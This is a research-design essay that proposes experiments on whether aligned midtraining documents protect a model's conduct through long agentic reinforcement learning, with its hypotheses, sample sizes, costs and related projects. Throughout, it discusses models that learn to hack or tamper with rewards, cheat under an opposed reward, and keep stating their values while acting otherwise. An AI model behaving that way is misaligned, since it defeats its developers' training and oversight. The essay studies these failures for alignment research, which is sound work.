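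A long run also needs many different tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents fitted for an 8-billion-parameter model imply that doubling a factor reduces its contribution to the loss by about 25% for environments, 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts per task. A run that repeats a small set of tasks would therefore add computation but give the model little new to learn.

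Even 8,000 updates would be a small dose by frontier standards. Based on the published figures below, each run would use about 8,200 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million on newer processors. That is roughly 850 times as much, or almost ten more doublings. The experiment can show how conduct changes with each doubling up to 8,000 updates, but a claim about Beam's dose would still be an extrapolation.

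### What each hypothesis predicts

The table describes the rate of bad conduct on tests that neither the documents nor the training tasks cover.

| Hypothesis | Models with aligned documents | Models with neutral documents | Reward under which it should be clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting difference | Rate stays low | Rate stays higher | Indifferent |
| Gradual erosion | Rate rises a little with each doubling | Rate hardly changes | Indifferent |
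| Sudden loss | Rate stays low, then jumps | Rate jumps earlier | Opposed |
| Catching up | Rate stays low | Rate falls to the same level | Favourable |

Under an indifferent reward the difference might even grow. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses a model that chooses between a few options, where each update changes an option's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose two ways of succeeding earn the same reward, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a shared advantage A. Then

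rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) ∝ (p₁ − p₂) · A.

Training reinforces the more common way of succeeding more strongly, and its lead grows as long as the model sometimes fails. For example, if a model succeeds honestly 6% of the time and dishonestly 4% of the time, 60% of its successes are honest. Under these equations, the honest share reaches 82% by the time the model succeeds 91% of the time. A control that started at 50% would stay there on average, so the gap between the two models would grow from 10 points to 32. Under the natural policy gradient, on which the idealised model of the odds was based, the ratio of honest to dishonest successes wouldn't change.

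This model covers one task with three options, and Geodesic offers it as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about language models. It still gives the experiment a specific prediction to test. It also predicts that an opposed reward can look harmless at first. If honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always succeeds, a model that very rarely cheats at the start first learns to work honestly, and turns to cheating only after many more updates.

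Averaging across runs can make sudden loss look like gradual erosion. Suppose four runs each jump from 5% bad conduct to 60%, but at four different checkpoints. Their average rises from 5% to 19%, 33%, 46% and 60%, which looks like gradual erosion even though each run changed suddenly. The researchers should plot every run separately and also align the runs at the point where tampering began to rise sharply.

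There is some evidence for such jumps. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models trained on tasks where they could hack the reward. Their misalignment on other tests rose when they began hacking, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

The timing of the jump would also help distinguish two ways reinforcement could work. If a behaviour has to occur by chance before reward can reinforce it, a behaviour that is ten times rarer should take about ten times as many attempts to appear. That delays the jump by a little over three doublings of the dose, whatever the dose at which the control changes. If each update instead adds a constant to the behaviour's log-odds, starting with a rarer behaviour delays the change by a fixed number of updates, which would be hard to detect late in a long run.

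### Results that would refute a claim

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Heavy reinforcement learning erodes early character whatever it rewards | Under indifferent reward, the models with aligned documents get no worse |
| Early text still shapes conduct after heavy reinforcement learning | Under indifferent reward, the models with aligned and neutral documents end up alike on a test with room for a difference |
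| A good start protects a model against a bad reward | Under opposed reward, both groups start to cheat after about the same number of updates |
| Documents help only by making misconduct salient | The models with aligned documents do better than those with neutral documents |
| The amount of reinforcement learning matters more than what it rewards | The three rewards produce very different curves at the same dose |

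These tests have to measure conduct, because a model can keep stating its values after training has changed how it acts, as happened in the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues. They also have to measure conduct outside the training tasks. In another of Geodesic's toy models, an honest motive and a dishonest one produce the same actions during training but different ones elsewhere, so runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical training curves.

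A finding of no erosion would hold only up to 8,000 updates. If bad conduct rose by half a point with each doubling of updates, ten more doublings would add 5 points, which would be reassuring if the trend held. A flat trend is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because the rate of bad conduct would stay flat until the jump occurred.

### How many questions and how many runs

To detect a difference of δ between two rates near p, each model needs about

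n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

independent questions. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.20 and δ = 0.03, n is about 2,800.

The questions have to be independent. Tice and colleagues asked 4,174 questions in eight formats each, producing more than 33,000 answers, but a model's answers to eight versions of one question tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.7, the 33,000 answers provide about as much information as 5,700 independent ones. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, to about 1,400 if their answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5.

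None of this deals with variation between training runs. If we train the same model twice with different random seeds, the two copies will differ somewhat, and no number of questions can tell us whether a difference between a treated and a control model is larger than that. With k runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( (2/k) · (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) ),

where σ is the standard deviation between runs.

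Nobody has good estimates of σ for conduct after long reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues repeated some of their 32-billion-parameter runs with three seeds. The share of problems solved varied by at most half a point, but the rates of particular kinds of failure varied by up to 3.3 points. These failure rates seem closer to conduct than the success rate is, so 3.3 points is a sensible figure for planning, although an estimate from three runs is very rough.

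With one run per condition and 2,800 questions, the standard error is then 4.8 points, and infinitely many questions would only reduce it to 4.7. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 20 runs per condition. Four runs per condition could reliably detect differences of about 7 points. If σ turned out to be 1 point, four runs would probably be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

Behaviour could vary even more than this. The non-production experiments on Olmo did not consistently produce high misalignment across runs. In Geodesic's toy models, runs from the same starting point end up behaving differently because they happen to sample different things in the first few steps, especially when batches are small. Tice and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, though that research doesn't cover long reinforcement learning under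 an opposed reward.

Four runs are a small sample for detecting sudden losses. Even if none of the four learns to cheat, the true share of such runs that would learn to cheat could still be about half.

Each of the four repetitions should start again from midtraining. If all four start from a single midtrained model, they measure only the random variation in reinforcement learning, and the documents' apparent effect could still be an accident of that one midtraining run. The researchers should also choose the main comparison in advance, because the design produces 352 sets of results, and if they test everything, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance. The obvious choice is to compare aligned with neutral documents under the indifferent reward, after the last update.

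### What it would cost

Zheng and colleagues trained their agentic coding models on 256 H100 processors for about 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours for 4,000 updates. Their runs on reasoning without tools took about 11,300 GPU-hours for 8,000 updates. Extending an agentic run to 8,000 updates would take about 8,200 GPU-hours, assuming the attempts don't get longer.

The study by He and colleagues used about 61,000 GPU-hours. Its largest part, 324 runs of 1,000 updates each, took about 32,000 GPU-hours, or about 100 per run. A pilot with runs of this size could test all 12 conditions with very little compute.

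| Part | Number | H100-hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs with smaller models | 48 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning, about 5 billion tokens | 16 | 700 | 11,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8,000 updates | 48 | 8,200 | 393,000 |
| Tests of each checkpoint | 352 | 50 | 18,000 |
| Total | | | about 427,000 |

The midtraining figure assumes that the processors run at 40% of peak speed, and the testing figure is a guess. Tice and colleagues paid about $1.75 per GPU-hour, and at that rate the total would be about $750,000. That is a lot for a university group, but Khatri and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to study how reinforcement learning scales. The published agentic runs used programming puzzles in a sandbox, and realistic software projects would cost more.

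A team with less money could keep only the aligned and neutral documents and the indifferent and opposed rewards. Sixteen runs would take about 131,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or $230,000. This version could still test for erosion and for protection against a bad reward, but it couldn't check salience or test whether good and bad dispositions erode alike. Cutting the number of seeds instead would save as much, but then the team couldn't tell whether a moderate difference was real.

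### Variations worth their cost

The variation that adds documents from the start of pretraining takes the most compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so testing four kinds of document with four seeds each would take 16 runs and 320,000 GPU-hours before any reinforcement learning. This is not feasible for the larger Olmo 3, because each model would take 47 days on 1,024 GPUs, or more than a million GPU-hours.

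Minder and colleagues have released small models suitable for this test, including versions with reflections throughout pretraining and versions with the same reflections only at the end. A researcher could put both through reinforcement learning on mathematics or search almost immediately. The prediction is that the version with reflections throughout pretraining will keep more of its advantage. These models are too weak for long agentic tasks and there is only one run of each, so a clear result would justify a larger experiment but not replace it.

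The researchers would also replay safety data by mixing in examples equal to 5% of the training data, the share that repaired most of the damage in Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment. Replay adds no cost per run, but testing it with aligned and neutral documents under indifferent and opposed rewards takes another 16 runs. If replay keeps both groups of models at the same low rate of bad conduct even under the opposed reward, developers have a cheap remedy and the persistence of early text matters less. If it protects only the models trained on aligned documents, replay and aligned documents work better together.

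Testing two or three model sizes would show whether larger models retain the effects of the early text better. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 come from the same family, so they differ less in other ways. Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, could be the third. It uses only 12 billion parameters for each token, so it needs less than half the arithmetic per token of a conventional 32-billion-parameter model, though it needs more memory. But it belongs to a different family, so any difference between it and the Olmo models might not be due to size.

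The addition that would take the least compute is a second round of training that tries to restore whatever the run removed. It would test whether the models trained on aligned documents relearn it faster than the neutral ones. The researchers could also switch from the opposed reward to the favourable one for a few hundred updates. Recovery after that switch would be more relevant to a developer who discovers a loophole halfway through a run.

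### What outsiders can do

Researchers outside the large companies can run nearly all of these experiments on open checkpoints. Tice and colleagues have released their models, their tests and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so others can test how reinforcement learning affects those models without repeating the pretraining.

Baines and colleagues used a shortcut that avoids repeating a developer's post-training. They midtrained a base model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to the finished public model:

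W_new = W_finished + (W_midtrained − W_base).

They call this grafting. It gives outsiders a capable reasoning model with the intervention built in. But the documents' effect never goes through the developer's own fine-tuning, so a grafted model can show what later reinforcement learning does to the effect, but not whether it would have survived the earlier stages. Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning also updated only small add-on matrices and ran for 256 steps. A longer run that updates all the weights would be a natural next step.

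Open models also let outside researchers work at a useful size. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of Tice and colleagues' study, reports that his team has trained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model using midtraining, synthetic documents and fine-tuning. The model acted on what the documents taught and remained as capable as the version trained without them. He warns that this work takes more effort and computation than training small add-on matrices, and that feedback is slower.

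Outsiders can't reproduce a company's tasks, though, because they have no access to its training environments and graders, which may determine how often a model encounters a loophole. They also can't afford Beam's dose 48 times over.

### What a laboratory could do and publish

A company could use its own production run as one arm of the experiment. It would need a second model whose training data had neutral documents in place of the aligned ones, trained on the same tasks for as long as the budget allowed. If the second model stopped after an eighth of the run, the company could still compare the two at every checkpoint until then, for about 12% more reinforcement learning. With only one run of each model, it would have to estimate the variation between runs from smaller models. It could also test both models on tasks resembling its real traffic, which outsiders can't do.

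A company could publish most of what this question requires and still keep its tasks, its algorithm and the size of its run secret. It could report the scores of both models at each checkpoint, with the dose given as 1, 2, 4 and 8 times that of the first checkpoint instead of in GPU-hours. It could also report how far each model had moved from its starting point on a public set of prompts, how many runs it made, and whether tampering earned more or less reward than honest work in an audited sample of tasks, and it could release a sample of the documents. Readers would also want to know roughly how much compute the reinforcement learning used compared with pretraining, and a range such as "between 10% and 100% of pretraining compute" would be enough.

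OpenAI has already come fairly close. Its report on midtraining names the documents, describes the tests and tracks scores during reinforcement learning, but does not give the amount of compute or the recipe. An independent body could check a company's figures against the company's records. This would matter because companies have an interest in reporting that their methods work.

### Work announced or under way

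The closest project under way is at Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, that grew out of Tice and colleagues' work. In 2026 it announced that it was starting to stress-test different ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The team midtrains and fine-tunes large open models, mostly Nemotron 3 Super, then trains them with agentic reinforcement learning like that used in production to see how well they resist misalignment. Geodesic considers Nemotron 3 Super about as capable as o4-mini, which would make the results comparable with OpenAI's.

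Geodesic has access to Isambard, a British supercomputer with about 5,000 processors comparable to the H100. The whole experiment proposed here would use a tenth of that machine for about five weeks. The group also announced a philanthropic grant, which was not yet final at the time, and has advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It has moved away from pretraining models from scratch, partly because people at the companies advised that midtraining is easier for them to adopt. Its work will therefore probably provide little evidence about insertion from the first token.

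Geodesic also invites others to run a simpler experiment on persistence. Researchers would fine-tune a model to show a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and vary how often the habit appears at the start. They would then check how often it still appears after reinforcement learning. This is a clean test of the indifferent condition and needs little enough compute to repeat with many seeds. But a verbal habit is much shallower than a disposition such as honesty, so the result might not carry over.

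Minder and colleagues say they are working on larger versions of their experiment, and OpenAI has suggested that future studies control for evaluation awareness. As of early December 2026, none of these groups appears to have published an experiment that tests each kind of early text with each direction of reward and follows the models through a long reinforcement learning run.
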